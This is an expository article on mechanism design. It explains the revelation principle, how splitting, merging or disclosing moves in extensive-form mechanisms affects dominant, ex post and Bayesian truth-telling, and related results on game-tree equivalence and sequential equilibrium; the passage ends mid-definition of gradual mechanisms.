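# Incentive compatibility under transformations of extensive-form mechanisms, and the extensive-form revelation principle

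## What makes a sequential mechanism incentive compatible?

Mechanism design is the part of game theory that studies collective decisions in which the participants, called agents, know things the designer does not. For example, they may know how much they would pay at an auction or which schools they prefer for their children. The designer chooses a mechanism, which is a set of rules that turns the agents' moves into an outcome, and the agents then play it as a game, each for her own benefit. A mechanism is incentive compatible if telling the truth is an equilibrium of that game.

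Two mechanisms can gather much the same information in different ways. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder writes down one number without seeing the others'. In a Japanese auction, the auctioneer calls out rising prices, and each bidder says at each price whether she is still interested. The Japanese auction is an extensive-form mechanism, which is a game tree that agents with private information play move by move, with an outcome at each end point.

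Much of the theory ignores the game tree, as the revelation principle allows. Roughly, if a designer can get an outcome in an equilibrium of some mechanism, she can also get it by asking all agents for all their information at once, with honesty as an equilibrium. Economists call this simultaneous version the direct mechanism. Converting a direct mechanism into a sequence of moves is much riskier, because splitting a report over several moves can make honesty no longer optimal. Whether it does depends on how the report is split and on the definition of equilibrium.

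### A small tree

In a simple example, two agents each receive one of three items, a, b and c, and each agent cares only about which item she gets. An agent's *type* is her private information, here her ranking of the items, so each agent has six possible types. A *social choice function* is a rule that assigns an outcome to every profile of types. The rule here is a serial dictatorship, in which agent 1 gets her favourite item and agent 2 gets whichever of the other two she ranks higher. The obvious way to run it is to let agent 1 publicly take an item and then agent 2 take one.

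```
1 takes a ─┬─ 2 takes b:  outcome (a, b)
           └─ 2 takes c:  outcome (a, c)
1 takes b ─┬─ 2 takes a:  outcome (b, a)
           └─ 2 takes c:  outcome (b, c)
1 takes c ─┬─ 2 takes a:  outcome (c, a)
           └─ 2 takes b:  outcome (c, b)
```

An *information set* is a set of decision points that the agent who moves there cannot tell apart. Agent 2 sees what agent 1 took, so each of her three decision points is its own information set. To hide agent 1's choice, the designer would have to put all three in one information set. The definitions in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Nagel and Saitto, 2025) require decision points in the same information set to offer the same actions, because otherwise agent 2 could infer that choice from the actions offered. The designer therefore could not offer "take b" at only some of the three points, and would have to ask agent 2 for her ranking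 and apply it afterwards.

*Perfect recall* means that an agent never forgets what she did or what she once knew. All decision points in one of her information sets must follow the same sequence of her own earlier information sets and moves. In the tree above, each agent moves once, so this condition holds automatically. If the designer instead asked agent 1 whether a was her favourite and later asked her to move again, none of her information sets could contain both points that follow a "yes" and points that follow a "no".

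A *strategy* fixes an action for every type the agent might have at every information set where she might have to move, including those that play may never reach. For each type, agent 2 needs a plan for what to take if a is gone, if b is gone and if c is gone. She has two choices in each case, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible plans. If she ranks a over b over c, her honest plan is to take b when a is gone and a otherwise.

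There are eight plans but only six rankings. The two extra plans are cyclic. One takes b when a is gone, c when b is gone and a when c is gone, and the other makes the opposite choice each time. No ranking produces either plan, and an agent with sensible preferences would have no use for them, but the tree allows them. Much of what follows depends on such plans, which exist in a tree but correspond to no type.

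### Three meanings of incentive compatible

Let $s_i(\theta_i)$ be the plan that agent $i$'s strategy prescribes when her type is $\theta_i$, and let $\sigma_i$ be any plan that the tree allows her. The subscript $-i$ denotes all the other agents. Let $g(\sigma)$ be the outcome when the agents follow the plans $\sigma$, and let $u_i(x,\theta_i)$ be the value of outcome $x$ to agent $i$ when her type is $\theta_i$. Her value for a given outcome depends only on her own type, an assumption called private values.

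The strategy $s_i$ is *dominant* if

$$u_i\big(g(s_i(\theta_i),\sigma_{-i}),\theta_i\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(g(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}),\theta_i\big)\quad\text{for all }\theta_i,\ \sigma_i,\ \sigma_{-i}.$$

Here $\sigma_{-i}$ ranges over every plan the others could follow, including plans that fit no type and plans that react to what agent $i$ has done. Agent $i$ need not know the others' preferences or even believe that they are rational.

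A profile of strategies is an *ex post equilibrium* if

$$u_i\big(g(s_i(\theta_i),s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(g(\sigma_i,s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i\big)\quad\text{for all }i,\ \theta_i,\ \theta_{-i},\ \sigma_i.$$

Agent $i$ would not regret her play even after learning everybody's type, whatever the others' types are, as long as the others follow their prescribed strategies. Nagel and Saitto argue that this condition on the others' play is a large concession compared with dominance, though it looks small. Rationality alone is no longer enough to predict play. Each agent must hold an exact belief about the others' strategies, these beliefs must be consistent with one another, and any agent who is indifferent between two moves must choose the one the others expect.

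*Bayesian* incentive compatibility asks for less again. The agents share a probability distribution over types, and the prescribed plan has to be best only on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i\big(g(s_i(\theta_i),s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i\big)\,\big|\,\theta_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_i\big(g(\sigma_i,s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i\big)\,\big|\,\theta_i\big]\quad\text{for all }i,\ \theta_i,\ \sigma_i.$$

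Agent $i$ must now trust both the others' strategies and her own estimate of how likely their types are. Dominance implies ex post equilibrium, which in turn implies Bayesian equilibrium because an inequality that holds for every profile of types also holds on average. Neither converse holds in general.

In a direct mechanism with private values, however, dominant and ex post truth-telling coincide. A plan there is just a report, and every possible report is the honest report of some type. "Whatever the others do" and "whatever types the others honestly have" therefore cover exactly the same cases. Both conditions reduce to a property of the social choice function $f$:

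$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)\quad\text{for all }i,\ \theta_i,\ \theta_i',\ \theta_{-i}.$$

A social choice function with this property is *strategy-proof*, meaning that no agent gains by misreporting her type, whatever the others report. The serial dictatorship is strategy-proof because agent 1 gets her favourite by naming it, and agent 2's report doesn't affect which two items remain for her. In a tree the coincidence no longer holds, because agents can have plans that don't correspond to any type.

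### The revelation principle and its proof

According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Several researchers, including Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, and separately Myerson, extended it to Bayesian equilibrium in 1979. If some mechanism implements $f$ in dominant strategies, then truth-telling is a dominant strategy in the direct mechanism for $f$. Likewise, if some mechanism implements $f$ in ex post or Bayesian equilibrium, then truth-telling is an equilibrium of the same kind in the direct mechanism.

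*Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), a set of Brown University lecture notes, gives a short proof for games in which everyone moves at once, and it carries over to trees almost unchanged. The adapted proof starts from a tree and equilibrium strategies $s$ that lead to $f$.

1. The designer asks every agent for her type, all at the same time.
2. She then plays the tree herself, on everyone's behalf. At each information set of agent $i$ she makes the move that $s_i$ prescribes for the type agent $i$ reported.
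3. She carries out whatever outcome the path ends in.

Step 2 relies on a strategy being a full plan. Because the plan specifies an action at every information set, the designer always has instructions, whatever the other agents report. An agent also loses nothing by committing in advance, since her plan already includes her response to anything she might learn during the game.

Now suppose that agent $i$, whose type is $\theta_i$, thinks of reporting $\theta_i'$. All this does is make the designer play $s_i(\theta_i')$ for her instead of $s_i(\theta_i)$. But $s_i(\theta_i')$ was already open to her in the original game. She could have sat down and played as if her type were $\theta_i'$, and in equilibrium that did not pay. In symbols,

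$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)=u_i\big(g(s_i(\theta_i'),s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i\big)\le u_i\big(g(s_i(\theta_i),s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i\big)=u_i\big(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big).$$

The middle step is the equilibrium condition of the original game. Under dominant-strategy or ex post equilibrium, it holds for each $\theta_{-i}$ separately, while in the Bayesian version every step holds in expectation. An agent who could gain by misreporting could therefore also have gained by deviating in the original game.

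Brown's worked example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. Bidding half one's value is a dominant strategy. With values of 100 and 60, the bids are 50 and 30, and the winner pays 60. The matching direct mechanism collects reported values, halves them for the bidders, and runs the original auction on the results. The winner again pays 60, which is the second-highest report, so the direct mechanism is the ordinary second-price auction.

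The revelation principle is useful for proving impossibility results. In the blog post *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle*, badger (2014) describes two housemates deciding whether to paint a room for $300, where each privately knows how much the paint job is worth to them. They want a procedure that paints the room exactly when their values add up to at least $300, covers the bill without outside money, and leaves neither of them worse off for taking part. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no such procedure exists, even in Bayesian equilibrium, when the values are independent and the right decision is not known in advance. They needed to rule out only direct mechanisms, because the revelation principle extends the result to all other mechanisms, including any form of bargaining over several rounds.

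The direct mechanism reproduces one equilibrium of the original game, but the original game may have had others, and the direct mechanism may have new ones. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives a small Bayesian example of this problem. Two agents each have type 0 or 1 and report it. Each earns 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and loses 1 if only one of them lies. It is an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, but also for both to lie, which the designer likes less. Whitmeyer then gives each agent a third message, with payoffs such that sending it is always better than lying and, once nobody lies, telling the truth is better than sending it. The only equilibrium of the enlarged game is for both to tell the truth. No direct mechanism can achieve this, because it has exactly as many reports as types and so cannot include a third message. Whitmeyer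 also proves that the revelation principle can hold in every environment only if the designer assumes that the agents will play the equilibrium she likes best.

### The proof does not run backwards

Hardly anyone recommends always using the direct mechanism in practice. As badger notes, a full type may be too complicated to communicate, and people may worry about privacy or doubt that the operator will follow the announced rules. The usual remedy, according to the Nobel Prize's account, is to find the best direct mechanism and then "translate back" into something more realistic. The revelation principle does not guarantee that this second step works. Its proof starts from a tree with a known equilibrium and uses only the inequalities that compare one type's plan with another type's plan. Those inequalities do not imply the ones for all the other plans in the tree.

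Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, show how much does carry over for gradual mechanisms, which are sequential mechanisms where each move narrows the set of types the agent has claimed to have. In the tree above, for example, when agent 1 takes a, she in effect reports that her ranking is one of the two with a on top. An agent tells the truth by always choosing the set that contains her real type. Truth-telling can be dominant in a gradual mechanism only if the social choice function is strategy-proof. Strategy-proofness is also sufficient if the mechanism is static, meaning that nobody learns anything about the others before acting, but it may not be sufficient otherwise.

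The serial dictatorship over a, b and c is a simple example. Suppose the social choice function stays the same, with agent 1 still getting her favourite item, but the order of play is reversed. Agent 2 reports her ranking first. The designer then tells agent 1 only whether agent 2 ranked a highest, and agent 1 names her item. Agent 2 receives whichever of the two remaining items she ranked higher in her report.

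Suppose agent 1 plans to take a if agent 2 ranked it first, and to take b otherwise. Agent 2's true ranking is a over b over c. If she reports it, agent 1 takes a, and she ends up with b. If she instead reports b over a over c, agent 1 takes b, and she gets a, her favourite. Truth-telling is therefore no longer dominant for her, although the social choice function is still strategy-proof.

Agent 2's reason to lie comes from the message to agent 1, rather than from the order of moves alone. Agent 1 now has two information sets and three items to choose from at each, so she has nine plans. Three of them ignore the message, and these are the honest plans of her six types. The other six respond to the message and are not honest plans for any type. Four of these six are harmless, but the two that take item a after a "yes" and some other item after a "no" give agent 2 a reason to lie. If the designer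 had not sent the message, agent 1 would not have had any of these six plans, and truth-telling would have been dominant for both agents, even with agent 2 still going first.

Truthful bidding can also fail to be optimal in a second-price auction, as Wang and Zheng point out, if bidder 2 sees bidder 1's bid before making her own. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 5, and bidder 2 plans to bid 6 if she sees a bid of exactly 5 and 0 otherwise. Bidder 1 then loses by bidding truthfully, but would win and pay nothing by bidding 4.

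Agent 1 would have to be foolish or spiteful to behave like this, since she cares only about her own item and, whatever her type, the plan sometimes has her take one that is not her favourite. Truth-telling remains an ex post equilibrium in the reversed tree because an honest agent 1 takes her favourite whatever the designer tells her, and agent 2 then gains nothing by lying. Dominance, however, requires that agent 2 not have to rely on agent 1's honesty. More generally, Nagel and Saitto prove that, for any mechanism with a dominant-strategy equilibrium, some further disclosure of earlier moves destroys dominance but preserves the ex post equilibrium, unless the equilibrium would satisfy a much stricter condition, obvious dominance, if everyone could see every earlier move.

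In the original tree, agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 learns exactly which item she took, which is far more than agent 1 learns in the reversed tree. Yet truth-telling is dominant for both agents. Agent 1 already has her item by the time agent 2 can react, and even the two circular plans cannot take it away. Nobody can react to agent 2, because she moves last. The incentive to tell the truth therefore depends on whether the agent who receives information can still affect the payoff of the agent it is about. The amount of information a tree reveals is a poor guide to that incentive.

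A designer who wants to use a mechanism other than the direct one thus needs to know which changes to a tree (splitting a move, merging two moves, disclosing an earlier one) preserve incentives, and under which solution concept. She may also want a property that the direct mechanism cannot provide, such as obvious dominance, which a clock auction can satisfy where the sealed-bid second-price auction does not. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, prove a separate revelation principle for obvious dominance, in which a gradual mechanism replaces the direct one. What can replace the direct mechanism under other solution concepts, such as sequential equilibrium, which requires optimal play even at points that nobody expects to reach?

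## Which changes to a game tree leave the players' strategies unchanged?

The safest change to a mechanism leaves every agent with the same plans and every combination of plans with the same outcome. Game theorists catalogued such changes long before mechanism designers needed them. They studied ordinary games, in which the participants are called players and everyone knows the payoffs. Thompson's 1952 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, described four simple transformations. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) define each one formally in *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information*, a chapter of their textbook.

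### Thompson's four transformations

*Interchange of moves* reverses the order of two players' moves when the later player does not see what the earlier one did. Below, player 1 plays U or D, player 2 plays L or R, and w to z are outcomes. In each tree, the second mover's two decision points form a single information set.

```
before                              after
1 plays U ─┬─ 2 plays L:  w         2 plays L ─┬─ 1 plays U:  w
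           └─ 2 plays R:  x                    └─ 1 plays D:  y
1 plays D ─┬─ 2 plays L:  y         2 plays R ─┬─ 1 plays U:  x
           └─ 2 plays R:  z                    └─ 1 plays D:  z
```

*Coalescing* merges two consecutive moves of one player who learns nothing between them. For example, if player 1 first says whether she wants item a, and chooses between b and c only if she passes, coalescing replaces the two moves with a single choice among a, b and c.

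```
before                              after
1 takes a:                a         1 takes a:  a
1 passes ──┬─ 1 takes b:  b         1 takes b:  b
           └─ 1 takes c:  c         1 takes c:  c
```

The formal condition is that one action at the earlier information set leads to every point of the later one, and to nothing else. If another player moved in between and player 1 learned something about that move, she would have several information sets after passing, and merging would take away her chance to respond. Osborne and Rubinstein argue that where the condition holds, a rational player has to plan ahead anyway, because she can't tell what passing is worth to her until she knows whether she would then take b or c.

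*Adding a superfluous move* gives a player a choice that has no effect. In the tree on the left, player 2 moves only if player 1 goes on. On the right, she also moves if player 1 stops, but the outcome is then x whatever she does. Her two decision points on the right form one information set, so she no longer knows whether her choice affects the outcome.

```
before                              after
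1 stops:                  x         1 stops ───┬─ 2 plays L:  x
1 goes on ─┬─ 2 plays L:  y                    └─ 2 plays R:  x
           └─ 2 plays R:  z         1 goes on ─┬─ 2 plays L:  y

└─ 2 plays R:  z
```

The argument for treating these trees as equivalent is that player 2 can choose as if player 1 had continued, because her choice affects the outcome only if he did.

*Inflation–deflation* changes only the information the rules give a player about her own earlier moves. The tree below has two versions, one in which player 1's two later decision points are separate information sets and one in which they form a single set, as if she did not know whether she had played U or D.

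```
1 plays U ─┬─ 1 plays L:  w
           └─ 1 plays R:  x
1 plays D ─┬─ 1 plays L:  y
           └─ 1 plays R:  z
```

The two versions are equivalent only if we assume that player 1 can work out where she is in the game tree by remembering what she did, even if the rules don't give her that information.

### The reduced normal form

The *normal form* of a game is a table of the payoffs from every combination of strategies. Some of its rows are usually redundant. In the example above, player 1 has four strategies before coalescing, because a strategy that starts by taking a must still specify what she would do after passing. "Take a, but b if I had passed" and "take a, but c if I had passed" always lead to the same result. The *reduced normal form* keeps only one of any group of strategies that give all players the same payoffs, whatever the other players do. Player 1 then has three strategies,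 the same number as after coalescing.

The same reduction works for inflation–deflation. In that tree, a player has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies if she knows her own first move and 2 × 2 = 4 if she doesn't. The reduction leaves four strategies in both cases, one for each outcome.

All four transformations preserve the reduced normal form. Thompson also proved that if two finite games have the same reduced normal form, some sequence of the four transformations turns one into the other. His theorem excludes games in which an information set contains two points on the same path. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, proposed two more transformations to deal with moves of chance. De Bruin (1999), in *Game Transformations and Game Equivalence*, gave a uniform proof that all six preserve the reduced normal form.

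The transformations are more powerful in combination than they look individually. In the superfluous-move example, player 2 originally sees player 1 go on before she acts. Once she has the extra move, she acts without knowing what player 1 did, so interchange applies. The order of play then no longer matters, and both players might as well move at once.

Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, objected to inflation–deflation, arguing that it changes a game strategically because it can turn a game with perfect recall into one without it. This loss of memory matters if, for example, player 1 wants to play U then L half the time and D then R the other half. She can match her second move to her first if she knows what the first was, but if she doesn't and randomises separately at each information set, she will sometimes play U then R.

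Osborne and Rubinstein offer a reading under which the transformation is harmless. An information set could represent only what a player learns from the situation itself, and she could add what she remembers. Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2020), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, side with Elmes and Reny because they regard memory as a trait of the player, like her preferences, rather than part of the rules.

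Elmes and Reny showed that inflation–deflation is unnecessary for finite games with perfect recall. Two of the other three transformations, together with a modified version of the third, the superfluous move, can reduce any such game to its reduced normal form while preserving perfect recall at every step. Kasberger's *The strategic equivalence of extensive form games revisited* (2013) rederived the result in a different formal framework.

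### Equivalence without payoffs

The reduced normal form is awkward for a mechanism designer to use because it depends on the agents' payoffs, which she doesn't know. Two plans might lead to different end points that happen to be worth the same to everyone. The plans would be duplicates in a payoff table, but a slight change in one agent's type would make them distinct again.

Battigalli and colleagues therefore leave payoffs out. Let $\zeta(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})$ be the end point that play reaches under the plans $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_{-i}$. Two plans of player $i$ are *behaviourally equivalent* if

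$$\zeta(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})=\zeta(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})\quad\text{for all }\sigma_{-i}.$$

Kuhn proved that two plans of player $i$ lead to the same end point, whatever the other players do, exactly when they let play reach the same information sets of player $i$ and choose the same actions there. Such plans are behaviourally equivalent, and they can differ only at information sets that player $i$'s own earlier moves rule out. A class of behaviourally equivalent plans is a *structurally reduced strategy*. Two trees are behaviourally equivalent if their structurally reduced strategies and their end points can be matched one to one so that matching strategies always lead to matching end points.

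This definition is stricter than Thompson's. It rules out adding a superfluous move, because the tree has three end points before the change and four after. That leaves coalescing and interchange, each of which may run in either direction. Battigalli and colleagues prove that two finite trees with perfect recall and no moves of chance are behaviourally equivalent if and only if a chain of these changes connects them. Their version of interchange can also make two moves literally simultaneous, since they allow several players to act at the same point. They concede that players may not see even this change as neutral, because only someone who moves first can worry that another player is spying on her.

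Coalescing moves and making moves simultaneous both simplify a tree, and a designer can repeat them until neither applies. The order affects the intermediate steps, since coalescing two moves can remove an opportunity to make others simultaneous, but every tree has only one minimal form, apart from the labels.

In *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger found a complication in converting the table back into a tree. In their example, player 1 can stop or continue, then player 2 can stop or continue, and then player 1 chooses again.

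```
1 stops:                                  w
1 goes on ─┬─ 2 stops:                    x
           └─ 2 goes on ─┬─ 1 stops:      y
                         └─ 1 goes on:    z
```

After reduction, player 1 has three strategies and player 2 has two. No tree with these four end points has exactly those strategies before reduction. In such a tree, player 1 could move only once, with three choices, and player 2 only once, with two. If player 1 went first, two of her choices would have to end the game at once, but only one of her strategies leads to the same end point whatever player 2 does. If player 2 went first, one of her choices would have to end the game at once, but neither of her strategies leads to the same end point whatever player 1 does. This is compatible with the theorem of Battigalli and colleagues, who look for a tree that has the given table *after* reduction. The tree above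 is minimal, so it is the one they would recover.

### The same idea for gradual mechanisms

Chew and Wang (2022), in *Information Design of Dynamic Mechanisms*, restate behavioural equivalence in terms of who learns what. In a gradual mechanism, as they describe it, an administrator privately sends an agent a form listing several categories of types and a message about how the others have filled in their forms. The agent then ticks the category that contains her type.

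At each of her information sets $h_i$, agent $i$ has learned that the others' reports lie in some set $\Theta_{-i}(h_i)$, and has reported that her own type lies in some set $\Theta_i(h_i)$. These pairs make up her *information flow*. Chew and Wang call two gradual mechanisms informationally equivalent if they satisfy the following conditions:

1. They implement the same social choice function, and the administrator ends up with the same information about the agents' types.
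2. For every information set $h_i$ in either mechanism, the other mechanism has an information set $h_i'$ at which the agent has learned the same about the others and has revealed no more about herself: $\Theta_{-i}(h_i')=\Theta_{-i}(h_i)$ and $\Theta_i(h_i')\supseteq\Theta_i(h_i)$.

They prove that gradual mechanisms are informationally equivalent exactly when they are behaviourally equivalent. Each class of equivalent mechanisms also contains a single *immediate* mechanism, which asks an agent a further question only if she has learned something new about the others, and does so as soon as there is new information to give her. One finds it by going through each agent's information sets along every path, deleting those where she would say more without having learned more, and rebuilding the tree from what remains.

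In the serial dictatorship, for example, the designer might ask agent 1 whether a is her favourite item and, if not, whether she prefers b or c. Agent 1 learns nothing between the questions, so in the immediate mechanism she just names an item. Or suppose agent 2 reports her ranking first and agent 1 then chooses without learning anything about it. The designer could have asked agent 1 without waiting for agent 2's report, so in the immediate mechanism both agents report at once.

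The original tree, where agent 2 sees which item agent 1 took, belongs to a different class. Agent 2 has eight plans in that tree but only six possible rankings to report in the direct mechanism. The difference comes from illuminating, which means disclosing an earlier move. Illuminating gives an agent new plans, so it is not one of the transformations considered here.

### Why dominance and Nash equilibrium survive

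Dominance and Nash equilibrium depend only on which outcomes the available plans lead to. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies the others use. The ex post and Bayesian equilibria of mechanism design are versions of Nash equilibrium for agents with private types.

Suppose that $G$ and $G'$ are behaviourally equivalent mechanisms, and let $\varphi_i$ match each structurally reduced strategy of agent $i$ in $G$ with its counterpart in $G'$. Matching strategies lead to the same outcome, so $g'(\varphi(\sigma))=g(\sigma)$ for every $\sigma$. If $s_i$ is dominant in $G$, it follows that

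$$u_i\big(g'(\varphi_i(s_i(\theta_i)),\varphi_{-i}(\sigma_{-i})),\theta_i\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(g'(\varphi_i(\sigma_i),\varphi_{-i}(\sigma_{-i})),\theta_i\big)\quad\text{for all }\theta_i,\ \sigma_i,\ \sigma_{-i}.$$

Every reduced plan in $G'$ is $\varphi(\sigma)$ for some plan $\sigma$ in $G$, so these are all the inequalities that dominance requires in $G'$. Plans that the reduction treats as duplicates only repeat the same inequalities. For ex post equilibrium, the same argument works when the other players follow their honest plans, and for Bayesian equilibrium one takes expectations on both sides.

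Because the argument does not depend on when anybody moves, it also covers the superfluous move and inflation–deflation, provided that agents can randomise over whole plans and not just separately at each information set.

Obvious dominance is more delicate. It requires that, where a strategy and a deviation first part, the worst outcome of the strategy is at least as good as the best outcome of the deviation. Chew and Wang count it among the solution concepts that survive behavioural equivalence, but a superfluous move can destroy it. Suppose the outcomes x, y and z in the earlier example are worth 0, 2 and 1 to player 2. In the original tree she moves only after player 1 goes on. L then gives her 2 and R gives her 1, so L is obviously dominant. After the change she might also be at the point where player 1 has stopped and she gets 0 regardless. The worst outcome of L is now 0, and the best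 outcome of R is 1. L is still dominant, but no longer obviously so. A designer who wants obvious dominance can rely on the two transformations of Battigalli and colleagues, but not on Thompson's full list. (Strong obvious dominance, under which an agent may not count even on her own later moves, can change under coalescing as well.)

### Sequential equilibrium and the order of mistakes

A Nash equilibrium puts almost no restriction on what players do at points that play never reaches. Kreps and Wilson introduced *sequential equilibrium* in 1982 to rule out unreasonable behaviour there. It consists of a strategy for each player and a system of beliefs, which gives the probability of each point in every information set. It has to meet two conditions:

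1. *Sequential rationality.* At every information set, the player's strategy is optimal from there on, given her beliefs and the others' strategies.
2. *Consistency.* The beliefs are the limit of beliefs that Bayes' rule yields when players take every action with some small probability, as those probabilities shrink and the strategies approach the equilibrium.

The second condition is needed because Bayes' rule alone does not determine beliefs at an information set that play reaches with probability zero. The small probabilities represent mistakes that might have led play there.

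Coalescing moves can change a game's sequential equilibria. In the following game, player 1 chooses Out, M or R. If she chooses Out, the game ends. Otherwise player 2 learns only that player 1 did not choose Out, and picks l or r. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| M | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| R | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

A game tree can have player 1 choose among Out, M and R at once, or have her first choose between Out and In and then, after In, between M and R. Player 2's two decision points form one information set in both trees.

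```
merged
1 plays Out:                            (2, 2)
1 plays M ──┬─ 2 plays l:               (3, 1)
            └─ 2 plays r:               (1, 0)
1 plays R ──┬─ 2 plays l:               (1, 0)
            └─ 2 plays r:               (0, 1)

separate
1 plays Out:                            (2, 2)
1 plays In ─┬─ 1 plays M ─┬─ 2 plays l: (3, 1)
            │             └─ 2 plays r: (1, 0)
            └─ 1 plays R ─┬─ 2 plays l: (1, 0)
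                          └─ 2 plays r: (0, 1)
```

In the merged tree, (Out, r) is a sequential equilibrium. Let $p$ be the probability that player 2 gives to M when she has to move. She expects $p$ from l and $1-p$ from r, so r is optimal whenever $p\le 1/2$. If player 2 plays r, player 1 gets 2 from Out, 1 from M and 0 from R, and Out is best. Since player 1 never plays M or R in this equilibrium, player 2's belief has to come from mistakes. Suppose player 1 plays R by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ and M with the much smaller probability $\varepsilon^2$. By Bayes' rule,

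$$p=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\;\to\;0.$$

Player 2 is then almost sure that player 1 played R, so r is her best reply. The definition does not require the mistake R to be rarer than the mistake M.

This equilibrium disappears when player 1 chooses in two steps. After In, M gives her 3 or 1 and R gives her 1 or 0, so M is better whatever player 2 does. Sequential rationality therefore requires her to play M there, even if she never expected to enter. Suppose again that she was supposed to play Out. She enters by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, and after entering she plays R by mistake with probability $\delta$. Player 2's belief is now

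$$p=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\delta)}{\varepsilon(1-\delta)+\varepsilon\delta}=1-\delta\;\to\;1.$$

The probability of entering cancels out, so only the choice between M and R matters. Player 2 must believe that player 1 played M, so she plays l. Player 1 then gets 3 by entering and 2 by staying out, so the only sequential equilibrium is In, M and l.

Osborne and Rubinstein find the same effect in a similar game. The merged tree has a sequential equilibrium with payoffs (3, 3), but the only sequential equilibrium payoffs in the two-step tree are (5, 1). They explain that player 1's strategy in the two-step tree also determines player 2's beliefs about M and R after an unexpected entry, while a strategy of Out in the merged tree does not determine the relative probabilities of M and R.

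Osborne and Rubinstein criticize consistency as an opaque technical assumption, and quote Kreps's own remark that "a lot of bodies are buried in this definition". But the example also works with *subgame perfection*, an older and weaker condition that requires equilibrium play in every part of the tree that forms a game of its own. In the two-step tree, the part after In is such a game, and (M, l) is its only equilibrium. The merged tree has no such part, so subgame perfection does not exclude (Out, r) there.

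### Should a solution concept notice the difference?

Kohlberg and Mertens argue that a self-enforcing prediction should satisfy *invariance*, meaning that it should be the same for all games with the same reduced normal form. They also require it to satisfy backward induction and iterated dominance, the repeated deletion of dominated strategies. Some games have no single equilibrium that meets all three conditions, so their solution concept selects sets of equilibria, and they prove that every game has at least one such set.

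Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, defend the idea behind invariance by arguing that a player who had to fix her whole plan in advance could think through everything that would occur to her during play, and that these thoughts would affect her incentives in exactly the same way. They still accept that games unfold over time and that backward induction is a valid way to reason about them.

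The example gives their view some support. The table alone shows that R is worse than M for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Once player 2 rules out R, she has no reason to prefer r, and if player 1 expects l, M is better for him than Out. (Out, r) is a sequential equilibrium of the merged tree only because player 2, if surprised that player 1 did not choose Out, may believe that he chose R, even though he had no reason to.

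Myerson's *proper equilibrium*, a stricter concept from 1978, solves this problem by requiring worse mistakes to be much rarer. If R is strictly worse than M, its probability can be at most a tiny fraction of M's. Player 2 must then believe that player 1 chose M, so (Out, r) is not a proper equilibrium even in the merged tree. Van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a normal form yields a sequential equilibrium in every tree with that normal form. A designer who is willing to use the stricter concept can therefore get a prediction that does not depend on the tree.

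Selten and others reply that reducing a tree to a table loses information. In the two-step tree, player 1 makes a fresh decision after she has given up Out, and player 2 knows it. In the merged tree she makes no such decision, and if she means to choose Out but slips, we have no basis for saying which of the other two moves she is more likely to make. On this view, the trees are different games, and a solution concept should treat them differently. The argument is convincing if unexpected moves are random slips, but much less so if player 2 takes them to be deliberate, because a deliberate player 1 would never choose R in either tree.

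Mailath, Samuelson and Swinkels (1993) narrow the disagreement in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*. They identify a property of information sets and subgames, called strategic independence, that the reduced normal form retains, and they use it to define counterparts of both within the reduced normal form. Some of the reasoning that seems to need a tree therefore works without one. Osborne and Rubinstein raise a more practical doubt. Thompson's transformations all assume that framing does not affect players, but psychologists have found that even small changes in how a problem is presented can greatly alter people's choices.

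Chew and Wang point out that a designer who relies on sequential equilibrium doesn't need every equilibrium to carry over to the new tree. She only needs the new tree to have an equilibrium with the same structurally reduced strategies as the one she wants. In the example, she can use either tree if she wants M and l, but if she wants Out, she has to keep player 1's choice as a single decision.

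## What do splitting, merging and disclosing moves do to dominant truth-telling?

Disclosing an earlier move gives an agent plans she did not have before, so a designer can't use the equivalence results for game trees to determine whether truth-telling stays dominant. In the serial dictatorship, it stayed dominant when agent 2 saw which item agent 1 took, but not in the reversed version, where agent 1 learned whether agent 2 had ranked item a first. Wang and Zheng found a test that distinguishes such cases. They break the difference between a gradual mechanism and the direct one into small steps, and prove that only one kind of step can stop truth-telling from being dominant. Their results apply to dominance, not to ex post or Bayesian equilibrium.

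### Gradual mechanisms

Let $\Theta_i$ be the set of agent $i$'s possible types. A gradual mechanism for a social choice function $f$ is a finite game tree with perfect recall that meets three conditions:

1. Every action of agent $i$ is a non-empty set of her types. By choosing it, she claims that her type is in that set.
2. The actions open to her at a decision point do not overlap, and together they make up exactly the set she chose last time, or all of $\Theta_i$ if she has not moved yet.
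3. At each end point $z$, the outcome is $f(\theta)$ for every profile $\theta$ in $\Theta(z)$, the set of type profiles that fit everybody's last claims.

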